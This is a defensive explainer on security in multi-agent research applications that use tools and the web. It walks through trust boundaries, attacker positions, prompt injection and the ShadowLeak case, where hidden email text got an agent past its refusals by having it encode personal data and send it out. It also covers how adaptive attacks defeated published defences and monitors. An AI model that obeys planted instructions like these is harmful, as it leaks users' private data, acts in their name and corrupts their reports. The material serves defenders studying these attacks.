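# Securing Multi-Agent AI Applications That Use Tools and the Web

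## How a multi-agent research application works and where outsiders can reach it

A multi-agent research application is a program in which several language models share the work of answering an open-ended question. One plans, while others search the web, read web pages and internal documents, and write. In some applications, one can also act on the result, for instance by emailing it. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell research systems under the name "deep research", and developers also build their own. A single run can draw on hundreds of sources and take tens of minutes, according to *Deep research*, OpenAI's guide for these developers.

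These applications have their own security problems because they read web pages written by strangers while also handling a company's private files and being authorized to act on an employee's behalf. Anyone who can put text on one of those pages can reach the application without breaking into a computer.

### The parts

A language model takes in text and produces text. Everything it works from at a given step sits in its context, one long stretch of text that holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the application has added since. An agent is a language model in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and continues until the task is done. It acts through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, such as fetching a page or sending an email, with named arguments:

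```json
{ "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": { "to": "analyst",
                 "subject": "Valve suppliers compared",
                 "attachment": "supplier-report" } }
```

The model only writes the function call as text. Ordinary software around the model reads that text, runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats. Many of the security problems start because the request has no field for the reason behind it, so a call prompted by the user's instruction looks exactly like one prompted by a sentence on a web page.

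Retrieval means fetching text from outside the model (from a search engine, a web page or a document store) and placing it in the context. Memory is text that the application stores outside the context and puts back later. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how Claude's research feature uses memory. The planning agent saves its plan to memory at the start because the software cuts the context short once it passes 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

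That planning agent is an orchestrator, which splits up the user's task and hands each part to a sub-agent. Anthropic found that a sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Earlier, shorter briefs, such as a bare instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, had led sub-agents to repeat one another's searches. All of these instructions are written in ordinary prose, including the passage in Anthropic's published prompts, quoted by the software writer Simon Willison, that tells the orchestrator to start about three sub-agents at once. The orchestrator calls a sub-agent as it would any other tool. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the arrangement as one in which each sub-agent treats the agent that called it as its user.

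Many tools run on someone else's server. Applications usually reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The application asks a server for its list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally states the arguments the tool takes (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). The model uses that text to choose a tool. The application opens a separate connection to each server and enforces security policy and user consent itself (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It also gathers context across those connections, so one model can read text from two servers that never exchange a message. The main MCP software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to the release post (Model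 Context Protocol, 2026), though automated builds inflate such counts.

One application usually involves several organisations. The model provider trains and serves the model, the application developer combines models, tools, retrieval and sub-agents into a product, and the deployer runs the product for its users. Text is untrusted content if anyone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered it, regardless of who owns the server where it is stored.

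### One run, from request to email

Consider a purchasing analyst at a manufacturing firm. The firm is invented, as are the three makers of industrial valves, Aldane, Berrick and Corrin, that already hold contracts with it. The firm deploys a research application that a software company built. The analyst types:

> Compare Aldane, Berrick and Corrin as valve suppliers for next year. Use our contracts and whatever is public about them. Email me the report.

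The application has six agents. The Planner is the orchestrator. It calls a Searcher, which queries a commercial search engine; a Reader, which fetches and summarises pages; an Archivist, which reads the firm's internal documents; a Writer; and a Sender, which can send email from the analyst's account.

At the start the Planner's context holds the developer's instructions, a list of the five sub-agents with their descriptions, and the request. The Planner draws up a list of topics (contract terms, deliveries, recalls, finances), saves it to memory and calls the Searcher with this text:

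> Find pages from the last two years on late deliveries, recalls and finances at Aldane, Berrick and Corrin. Prefer regulators, company accounts and the trade press. Return up to ten addresses per supplier, with one line on each.

The Searcher issues several queries and gets back titles, addresses and short extracts. The search engine chose their order, and the owners of the pages wrote the words. The Planner then passes nine addresses to the Reader:

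> Summarise what these pages report about Berrick's deliveries, recalls and finances. Give the date and address for each point.

That is the Reader's whole brief, and only a sliver of what the Reader receives. Each fetch adds a page to its context: the article, the comments under it, and any text that the page's code hides from human visitors. Twenty words from the Planner now sit beside many thousands from strangers. The Reader returns a summary:

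> Trade press, March: six-week delay at Berrick's second plant. Maintenance forum, June: two users report leaking seals on the newest model.

The analyst never mentioned seals, but two forum users did, so the Planner adds seals to its list and sends the Searcher out again to find independent tests of Berrick's seals.

Meanwhile the Archivist receives its part:

> From the contract store, extract unit price, delivery terms, penalties and end date for Aldane, Berrick and Corrin.

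It returns figures that the firm would not show to any of the three, among them Berrick's price of 41 euros a valve. With both halves in hand, the Planner calls the Writer:

> Write a four-page comparison with citations, for a purchasing analyst. Findings: Berrick charges 41 euros a unit (contract); six-week delay in March (trade press); leaking seals on the newest model (maintenance forum); ...

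Instruction and findings reach the Writer as one piece of text. The words in brackets are the only trace of where a finding came from, and they survive because the Planner happened to copy them. Peters-Gill and colleagues show the same construction in a working system, where the orchestrator's program builds its message to a notification agent by pasting a summary of database records onto the end of the instruction to send it. In the analyst's case the last brief is short:

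> Email the attached report to the analyst, with the subject "Valve suppliers compared".

The Sender turns this into the tool call printed earlier, and the run ends. The whole run would have involved a few dozen tool calls, since the rule of thumb in Anthropic's prompts is to use two to four sub-agents for a direct comparison, with 10 to 15 calls each.

The analyst's application uses separate sub-agents for the web and for the contracts, so no sub-agent has both tools, though the Planner reads the results from both. This separation is a design choice. In OpenAI's *Deep Research Agents Cookbook*, a worked example for developers, the first three agents only clarify and rewrite the user's question, and the last has both the web search tool and the connection to the internal document store.

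### The four stages

The survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the many designs of these agents to four stages.

In planning, the Planner breaks the question into sub-questions, writes queries and decides after each batch of reading whether to follow up, change direction or stop. Retrieval covers the queries and the fetching, so it includes the Searcher, the Archivist and the first half of the Reader's job. Evidence integration involves filtering the fetched material, judging its credibility, resolving conflicts and extracting the main points. The Reader does part of this when it summarises, and the Planner does the rest when it decides how much two forum posts should count against a supplier. The Writer handles report generation.

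Luo and colleagues deliberately separate retrieval from integration, because fetching a bad page and relying on it are different failures. They also note that most existing systems leave the model to judge credibility. The Sender comes after all four stages. The survey treats research agents as mostly read-only systems that cause harm mainly through the content of their reports, though it notes that recent products have begun to send emails, fill in forms and write code.

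A chatbot without tools has very little of this exposure. Its context holds what the developer and the user put there, though the user may paste in somebody else's text. The user also reads each reply before it has any effect.

A closer relative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) over a closed document store, in which the software fetches the passages most similar to the user's question and the model answers from them. This kind of RAG searches a curated collection once per question, using the question itself as the query. A deep research system, in Luo and colleagues' comparison, retrieves tens to hundreds of times from the open web and private documents, using queries that the planner and sub-agents write. Anyone can publish a web page, but an attacker who wants to plant a document in the closed store has to get past whoever maintains it. A planted document can spoil an answer in either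 system, but in the research system it can also affect what the agents search for next. The research system also produces a long report, where a false claim sits among dozens of correct citations and few readers check any particular one. Repeated searching gives some protection, since an agent that follows up and cross-checks may dilute the effect of a single false page.

### The five trust boundaries

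A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parties or components with different levels of trust. Luo and colleagues mark five, B1 to B5.

B1 lies between the user and the agent. The analyst is honest, but the Planner receives only the text she types, and another employee could type something else.

B2 lies between the agent and the web, where the Searcher queries search engines and the Reader reads pages. The survey calls it the widest of the five and the most studied, because the application controls neither the content nor its ranking.

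B3 concerns the parties involved in the search itself. An advertiser, a compromised search proxy or a third-party search service can insert or replace results before the Searcher gets them. The search provider also receives every query the Searcher sends, including the one about Berrick's seals.

B4 is inside the application. It is the loop in which material already read determines the next queries, and it also covers delegation and shared memory among sub-agents. In the example, it runs through the summary the Reader returns to the Planner, and through the plan in memory once the Planner has added seals to it. A developer who treats the network connection as the edge of the system will miss B4, because every message that crosses B4 comes from the application's own agents.

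B5 lies between the report and the people or programs that rely on it. The analyst may forward the report to a director, or another agent may read it next month as an internal document. If somebody publishes it, other systems can find it in their searches and use it as a source, including any errors in it.

Two crossings in the example fit this scheme badly. The first involves the contract store, which has no boundary of its own among the five. Berrick's lawyers wrote half of Berrick's contract, so by the definition above it is untrusted content in a trusted place. The second is the Sender's email. B5 covers what readers do with a report, but an email also moves data out of the firm, under the analyst's name, to whatever address the call contains.

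### Who might attack, and from where

Luo and colleagues also sort attackers by what they can do, on a scale from C0 to C6. The right-hand column applies each level to the analyst's request.

| Level | What the attacker can do | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing: nobody is attacking | The Writer cites an article that does not exist |
| C1 | Publish a page | Corrin puts up a "buyer's guide" that ranks Corrin first |
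| C2 | Edit a page that agents already read often | Somebody adds a comment to the forum thread on Berrick's seals |
| C3 | Control places in the search results | The operator of a compromised search proxy slips in one extra result |
| C4 | Submit requests | An employee with no access to the contracts asks the application for the prices in them |
| C5 | Watch queries or traffic | A search provider infers from the queries that a customer of Berrick is looking elsewhere |
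| C6 | Control a component that the application depends on | The company behind the Reader's page-fetching service alters the pages it returns |

These are better read as positions than as a ranking from weakest to strongest, which is how the survey presents them. A C5 observer cannot change the report, so it is weaker than a C1 publisher in that respect but stronger in another. C2 deserves particular attention because the attacker uses a page that already ranks well and doesn't need to compete for a place in the search results. C6 refers to the suppliers of the software, not the valve makers, and no study in the survey's core collection examines it.

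Outside attackers usually don't know the user's queries or the model and instructions behind the application. Corrin's buyer's guide can work even if Corrin doesn't know that the analyst exists. The page only has to be online when a customer's agent searches for valves.

### What needs protecting

Most discussions start with private data, which here includes the contract prices and the fact that the firm is comparing suppliers. Exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it, can happen without the Sender. *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, points out that material from a connected mailbox can end up in a query to another connected tool, during a run that often lasts more than ten minutes with no human in the loop.

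The user's authority covers whatever the application may do because the analyst may do it, such as opening the contract store or sending mail from her account. Someone who writes a web page has neither right. An attacker who gets an agent to use one of these rights on the attacker's behalf gains something even if no secret leaks. For example, a message sent from the analyst's account to Berrick's sales office would carry her name.

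An attacker can also make the report false. OpenAI's *deep research system card*, which documents the risks of the company's own product, lists this harm alongside exfiltration and gives the example of an attacker who gets the model to recommend the wrong product to a buyer. This kind of attack can lead a firm to sign with the wrong supplier without touching any of its files or accounts.

An attacker can waste money without stealing any, so this risk is easy to overlook. Anthropic reported in 2025 that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as chats, and that some early versions started 50 sub-agents for a simple query with no attacker involved. A web page that keeps suggesting more things to look up can run up the bill, while each extra search looks like thorough research.

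The survey has six security goals, and these four cover five of them. The sixth, keeping the system from writing harmful reports for a malicious user, concerns what the user may ask for rather than how to protect the user from outsiders.

An attacker can get at any of the four through control flow or data flow. Control flow is which tools the agents call and in what order. Data flow is the addresses, summaries, prices and names that one call returns and another takes as its arguments. The analyst's run should contain one call to `send_email`, addressed to her. If text on a page leads to a second call, addressed to Corrin, the attacker has changed the control flow. If planted text instead replaces the address in the original call, the attacker has changed only the data flow, but the prices still leave the firm. Peters-Gill and colleagues make the same distinction, and warn that an attacker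 who cannot influence the choice of calls can still do damage through the data inside a valid plan.

Control flow is hard to protect in a research application because the next step often depends on what the agents have just read. Anthropic says it uses agents because nobody can specify the path of an open-ended inquiry in advance. The Planner ran its second search, for tests of Berrick's seals, because of two forum posts by strangers, and this was sound research. An attacker could use the same route for indirect prompt injection, by hiding instructions for an agent in that forum thread. The Reader would return text from the thread, and the Planner would choose its next call based on that text.

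## Prompt injection: when an agent obeys the text it reads

Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions into a language model's input, which the model then follows instead of its assigned task. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the application. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves them in a web page, an email or a file that an agent will later read while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits the distinction to that paper and an earlier one by Perez and Ribeiro.

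In the valve comparison, instructions hidden in the forum thread on Berrick's seals would be an indirect prompt injection. An employee who isn't allowed to see the contracts could try a direct injection by telling the Planner to ignore the developer's access rules.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection differ in whom the attacker works against. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a user's attempt to get round the model designer's rules, usually to obtain harmful material. In a prompt injection, a third party turns the system against its user, for instance to copy private files or send email in the user's name. Not everyone keeps the terms apart; Google, for example, describes direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot.

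Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A carelessly written web shop builds each command by pasting in whatever the customer typed, between quotation marks. If a visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the quotation mark ends the text early and the database runs the visitor's command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command with a blank in it and sending the customer's text separately. The database interprets the command before filling the blank, so it can compare or store the text but never run it. This remedy doesn't work for language models, because they have no separate place for text that they should read but not obey.

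### One sequence of tokens

Software converts the whole context into tokens. The model then calculates which tokens are likely to come next, adds one to the context, and repeats. The developer's instructions, the analyst's request and the forum thread all go through this same calculation.

Applications use special tokens to mark where the user's turn begins and where a tool's result ends, but these markers are themselves part of the token sequence. The model learned during training to give more weight to text after some markers than after others, and how strongly it does so varies with the wording. No other program checks whether the sentence that prompted an action came from someone authorized to order it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) identifies this lack of a reliable boundary between instructions and data as the cause of prompt injection.

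Even a more careful agent would have trouble recognizing injections, because ordinary data often contains instructions. A supplier's page may tell buyers to request a quotation by form, and the Reader should report that. Another user may want an agent to carry out the steps in a manual. The same sentence can be data in one task and a command in another, depending only on what the user intends. Some injections don't look like a change of task. In one attack that Nasr and colleagues built, planted text redefined the terms of a request to rate a message's sentiment, so that the task became spam detection.

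People disagree about whether this defect is permanent. The security writer Bruce Schneier treats it as known that nobody can prevent prompt injection in the general case (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). A reader replied under the post that the paper behind this claim deals with jailbreaks and that a different architecture might avoid the problem, but found it plausible that models working on a single undifferentiated stream of tokens never will.

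### ShadowLeak, stage by stage

*ShadowLeak*, published by the security company Radware in September 2025, describes a complete proof-of-concept attack on ChatGPT's deep research agent. The agent had web browsing switched on and was connected to a Gmail account.

The attacker first sends the victim an email that looks like routine correspondence from a personnel department. Its HTML also contains text in tiny or white-on-white type, which a person won't notice but the agent will read. In this text, the attacker tells the agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the mailbox and look them up at a web address that belongs to the attacker. The attacker also claims that the agent has authorization, gives the web address an official-sounding name, and warns that the report will be deficient if the lookup fails.

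The attack starts when the user asks for deep research on the day's emails. The agent reads the real personnel email and the attacker's email, then opens the attacker's web address with the employee's details written into it. A web server can record every address that visitors request, so the request alone delivers the data. The agent doesn't ask for confirmation or show anything on the screen. It has private data, a stranger's text and a way to send data out, a combination that Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

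The agent refused Radware's plain request to send the data, and refused again when the email claimed that the user wanted this. Naming the browsing tool worked some of the time, and telling the agent to retry worked more often. The agent still would not put raw personal details into a web address, so the researchers had the model encode them first, on the pretext of security. Radware believes that the layer that carried out the request then received only a harmless-looking string of characters. With this change, the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests, though Radware does not say how many it ran.

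Earlier demonstrations, such as Aim Security's EchoLeak, leaked data when the application displayed an image on the user's screen from an address the attacker had chosen. OpenAI limits such images to known domains, but Radware found no similar limit on the addresses the agent could open. The ShadowLeak request also came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not inspect it with its web gateway or device monitoring.

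Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware doesn't describe what OpenAI changed, so the fix isn't evidence that any particular defence works. Radware, which sells a related product, recommends stripping hidden text from emails before an agent reads them. It also recommends monitoring whether the agent's actions still match the user's goal, which it considers the stronger measure.

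### How common injections are on the live web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches, labelling similar ones in groups and inspecting doubtful ones individually. They identified 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

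Site operators had placed four in five of these on their own sites. Most of the rest were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220 came from user comments, which is how a stranger would plant one in the forum thread on Berrick's seals.

Two search engines for internet-connected machines, Censys and Shodan, brought the total to 15,387. Most of these injections are crude. The most frequent template tells the model to drop its instructions and return random numbers, and 54 templates account for 95% of all cases. The researchers sorted them by purpose, and one injection could have several:

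| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the system that reads the page | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| No clear purpose beyond overriding the task | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Much of this is site owners defending themselves against scrapers. The 1,521 promotional injections are the ones that matter for the valve buyer. Some of them tell the model to treat the page as the authority on its subject. Human visitors would rarely notice the injections, since about 87% are in places browsers don't display or in text the page hides.

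The same study tested whether models follow such text. The researchers took 100 distinct injections from real pages and had 13 models summarise each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. When the software had reduced the page to plain text, the models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs, and the small models did so in 8%. When the models received the HTML, the rate was 1.1%. The researchers attribute the difference to clues in the HTML that the text was hidden, which are lost in plain text. A developer who strips pages down to save tokens may therefore make injections more effective. The HTML rate is somewhat too low, because a fifth of those runs ended in errors, mostly on pages too long for the model. In six cases a model reported the injection and followed it anyway.

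Google published its own search of Common Crawl for prompt injections in April 2026. It matched known phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each candidate, and had people review the results. Google found pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep agents away. It also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, which looked like experiments by individual site owners. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute count.

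Both searches depend on known phrases, and Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would miss disguised wording, other languages and pages that show their injections only to AI agents. Neither search covers private email, which Radware used. The figures are a fair guide to what an agent meets by accident, but the one-in-124,000 average does not apply when an attacker targets a particular firm's agents and chooses the page or mailbox to reach them.

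### Defences that act on the model or its input

The first group of defences trains the model to resist injected instructions. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described how to train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy. In this ranking, the system's instructions outrank the user's, and text from tools and web pages has no authority. SecAlign, from researchers at Berkeley and Meta, trains a model on examples in which the data contains an injection. Each example pairs an answer to the user's request with an answer to the injected one, and training makes the model more likely to give the first. StruQ, an earlier method, also trains a model to ignore instructions in the part of the input set aside for data.

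Two other defences change the model's input rather than the model itself, and each takes a few lines of code. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with delimiters and adds instructions on how the model should treat each. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last.

A classifier is a second model, usually a small one, that labels text as safe or suspicious before the main model reads it. PromptGuard, PIGuard, Google's Model Armor and a detector from Protect AI all work this way.

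Two further methods detect an injection by its effects. DataSentinel gives a detector model a secret word to repeat, followed by the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has diverted it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool results. A tool call that appears in both runs probably didn't come from the user's request, so MELON treats it as a sign of injection.

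In the valve application, the developer could run a classifier on each fetched page and put delimiters around the page before it reaches the Reader. The contracts that the Archivist reads and the tool descriptions from MCP servers can also carry injections, so the developer would have to do the same for them.

### Tests in which the attacker adapts

A fixed test replays a list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence and keeps revising it. The results can differ greatly. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed this with 12 published defences. For most of the 12, the originally reported attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal, was close to zero.

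The team's automated attacks all follow one loop. A program proposes a piece of planted text, runs it against the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to write the next version. In some experiments another language model did the rewriting, and in others the program trained the rewriting model on its own successes. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks. The results for the others were as follows:

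| Defence | Type | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Changed input | Above 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Changed input | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Success in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
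| Data Sentinel | Secret word | Bypassed in every case; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The fixed attacks had succeeded against spotlighting and sandwiching as little as 1% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks and encounter text planted to divert them. Meta SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark.

Many successful injections present the attacker's task as a step that the user's own task requires, such as a validation or a record that company policy demands. Repeating the user's request doesn't help, because the model carries out the attacker's task as part of that request. The injected text gets past a classifier because it looks like an ordinary office note, and a stricter classifier would also block genuine notes. Attackers defeated MELON by planting a condition that switched the injected instructions off whenever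 the task was a summary.

These figures come from determined attackers under favourable conditions. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power, attacked each defence separately and, when testing classifiers, let the attacking program see the classifier's confidence score. Even so, human contestants with only limited information about the systems succeeded in every scenario on a selected subset, where the automated search had a 69% success rate. The team warns against using these numbers to rank the defences, since the benchmarks differed, and still regards classifiers as useful against unsophisticated attacks.

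Dziemian and colleagues used a competition to test models rather than add-on defences. Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with support from the British and American government AI institutes and several model providers. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent was partway through a task, such as sorting email or reviewing code, and the contestant controlled one piece of text that the agent was about to read. An attempt usually succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. This concealment matters for the analyst, who sees the finished report and is unlikely to read a log of several dozen tool calls.

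Contestants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed sometimes, with failure rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite Opus 4.5's low failure rate, contestants beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate as attempts continued, against both strong and weak models. A model's score on a hard science test correlated only weakly with the success rate of attacks against it, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The provider's training seemed to matter more than general ability.

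The organisers then tried 2,679 successful attacks again, this time against all the models. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts had succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios, across nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Contestants did have that advantage, but the rates may still understate how often a persistent attacker would succeed. They count every failed draft as an attempt, whereas a real attacker can discard the failures and publish the version that works.

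### Results in developers' system cards

A system card is the document in which a developer reports the safety tests of a new model. The card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 has some of the lowest injection rates that any developer has reported. Schneier quotes the results on a benchmark from Gray Swan:

| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
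| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | not quoted | 16.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

The left-hand column is not enough to calculate the right-hand one. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that gives 38% within 15 attempts, nearly twice the measured rate. This is probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and never in others. An application's average rate can therefore hide a single task where attacks succeed almost every time.

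For browser agents, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. This result depends on two safeguards that Anthropic builds into some of its own products, one that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who builds on the model alone should plan with the rates measured without safeguards.

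The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 varies widely between tests. It was 0.5% in the public competition. On a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In Anthropic's browser test, which gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, 8.0% of attacks worked against the model alone and 1.4% worked when it had improved safeguards.

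An agent's vulnerability to prompt injection also depends on the kind of work it does. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced that 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%.

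Buyers can't easily compare providers on prompt injection. A comparison by VentureBeat in mid-2026 found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 had a single score, for connected data sources and known attacks, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

### Whether the problem is nearly solved

Newer models resist prompt injection better than earlier ones. On one benchmark, Anthropic cut the attack success rate within 15 attempts by more than half from one model to the next. The replayed competition attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Luo and colleagues found ordinary injection nearly ineffective in their 3,520 simulated research runs, and attack success rates for recent models are also close to zero on MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark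 for multi-agent applications. Nasr and colleagues' figures of 95% and above come from defences published by 2025, so they shouldn't be read as estimates for Opus 5.

A low score is not enough evidence to call prompt injection solved. Zero successes in 129 scenarios, counting each scenario once, is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. That calculation assumes the scenarios are a random sample of what the model will encounter, but attackers don't choose at random. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also scored near zero on earlier tests, where the attacks had not been adapted to those defences.

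Limits such as 15 or 100 attempts are also unrealistic. Suppose Corrin wants the Reader to leave out every complaint about Corrin's valves. It can buy access to the leading commercial models, build a rough copy of a research application, try thousands of versions of a page in private and publish only the one that works. Corrin wouldn't know the developer's instructions or which classifier screens the Reader's input, so its attack would be somewhat less reliable. But in the competition's replay, attacks that had succeeded against the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. Attacks that had succeeded against the strongest model often worked on the others too, so Corrin may not need to know which model the developer chose.

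Training, delimiters and classifiers are still worth having. Since 54 templates make up nearly all the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, even a simple filter should stop most of those an agent encounters by chance. Against a deliberate attacker, these measures block easy attacks and increase the number of attempts needed. They do little when a page contains no instructions. In Luo and colleagues' runs, an invented evaluation criterion stated as fact made the attacker's product the top choice in 16% to 28% of reports, and injection detection failed against it.

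None of them protects the Reader as reliably as the blank in a database command protects a web shop. The database won't run a customer's text as a command, however many versions the customer tries, but a trained model will follow injected instructions with some probability, which depends on the attacker's skill and changes with the next model update. Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from the choice of actions. So the developer of the valve application has to assume that some page will eventually get the Reader to follow its instructions, and decide in advance which files, tools and other agents the Reader can reach when that happens.

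## How autonomy widens the attack surface

An agent's autonomy is the extent to which it acts without a person deciding each step. More autonomy gives an attacker more chances during a run and lets a successful attack go further before anyone notices. Autonomy has four parts that a developer can measure separately, and an application can be strict about one and loose about another.

### The parts of autonomy

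The easiest part to measure is the number of tool calls an agent makes between human checks, which are moments when a person can see what the agent is doing and stop it. In the valve comparison, the analyst types a request and later receives an email, so all of the few dozen calls happen unchecked. The developer could add two checks by having the Planner show the analyst its list of topics and having the Sender wait for her approval, though people often approve things without reading them.

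Another part of autonomy is how much the content an agent has already read determines its next step. To measure this, the developer can run the same request twice with different text on the fetched pages and count the tool calls that change. The Archivist would look up unit prices either way, but the search for tests of Berrick's seals happened only because two strangers had complained about leaks.

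The range of tools depends on both their number and what each one accepts. One fetch tool that opens any internet address has a wider range than three tools that read only the contract store.

The last part is how reversible the actions are. The analyst can delete a bad draft but can't recall an email that has left the firm. Fetching a page can't be undone either, even though it changes nothing at the firm, because the request sends out whatever the agent has written into the address, as in ShadowLeak.

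### One model in eight designs

Autonomy is different from capability, which is what a model can do without restrictions. A very capable model that only drafts text for a person to send has little autonomy, while a much weaker model that runs for an hour with access to a payment tool has a lot.

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compared eight agent designs using the same mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the same 91 research questions. The study introduced attacks from 14 classes gradually over several turns of conversation. A run counted as a security break if its log showed, for example, an unauthorized tool call, a changed goal or an action taken on the orders of someone without authority. The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph, where the developer lays out the steps in advance, to 51% for AutoGPT, which plans and retries largely by itself.

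The team also loosened one setting at a time, such as tool scope or the number of retries. Breaks from attacks on delegation rose from 18% to 46%, and those from abuse of code execution rose from 22% to 49%. Breaks from poisoned retrieval and manipulated planning changed by less than ten percentage points. These two attacks depend mainly on how much content determines the agent's next step, so tighter budgets and fewer tools do little to prevent them. Removing the agent's persistent memory helped more, cutting these breaks by up to 35%.

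The exact figures deserve some caution. *Agent-Fence* is a preprint, and the model it tested is far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, although repeating part of the test with a second model gave the same ordering of designs. Some of its numbers also conflict. It marks all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, a label that requires a break rate of at least 30%, but reports an average break rate below 20% for that type of attack. The spread between designs is still good evidence that a developer can change an agent's exposure without changing its model.

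### The exposure formula

A simple formula shows how the length of a run affects the risk. Suppose the agent reads *n* pages. Let *p* be the share of pages that carry an injection, and *q* the chance that an injection works on the agent reading it. Each page then hijacks the agent with probability *pq* and fails to with probability 1 − *pq*. If the pages are independent of one another, the agent gets through all of them safely with probability (1 − *pq*)^*n*. The chance of at least one hijack during the run is therefore:

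1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*

If *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.02, each page has a 1 in 50,000 chance of hijacking the agent. Commercial research agents can visit hundreds of pages in a run, according to Luo and colleagues, so *n* = 200 is realistic. The chance of a hijack during such a run is about 0.4%. A firm that makes 1,000 of these runs a year has a 98% chance of at least one hijack, if the runs are also independent.

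When *pq* is this small, the result is very close to *n* × *p* × *q*, so reading twice as many pages doubles the exposure. If a model provider halves *q* through better training and the developer then lets each run read twice as many pages, the exposure returns to its original level.

The values of *p* and *q* here are invented. Khodayari and colleagues measured rates of one page in 124,000 and 3.9% of plain-text summaries on the live web. With those rates, the formula gives about one hijacked run in 16,000. A targeted attack can raise both rates.

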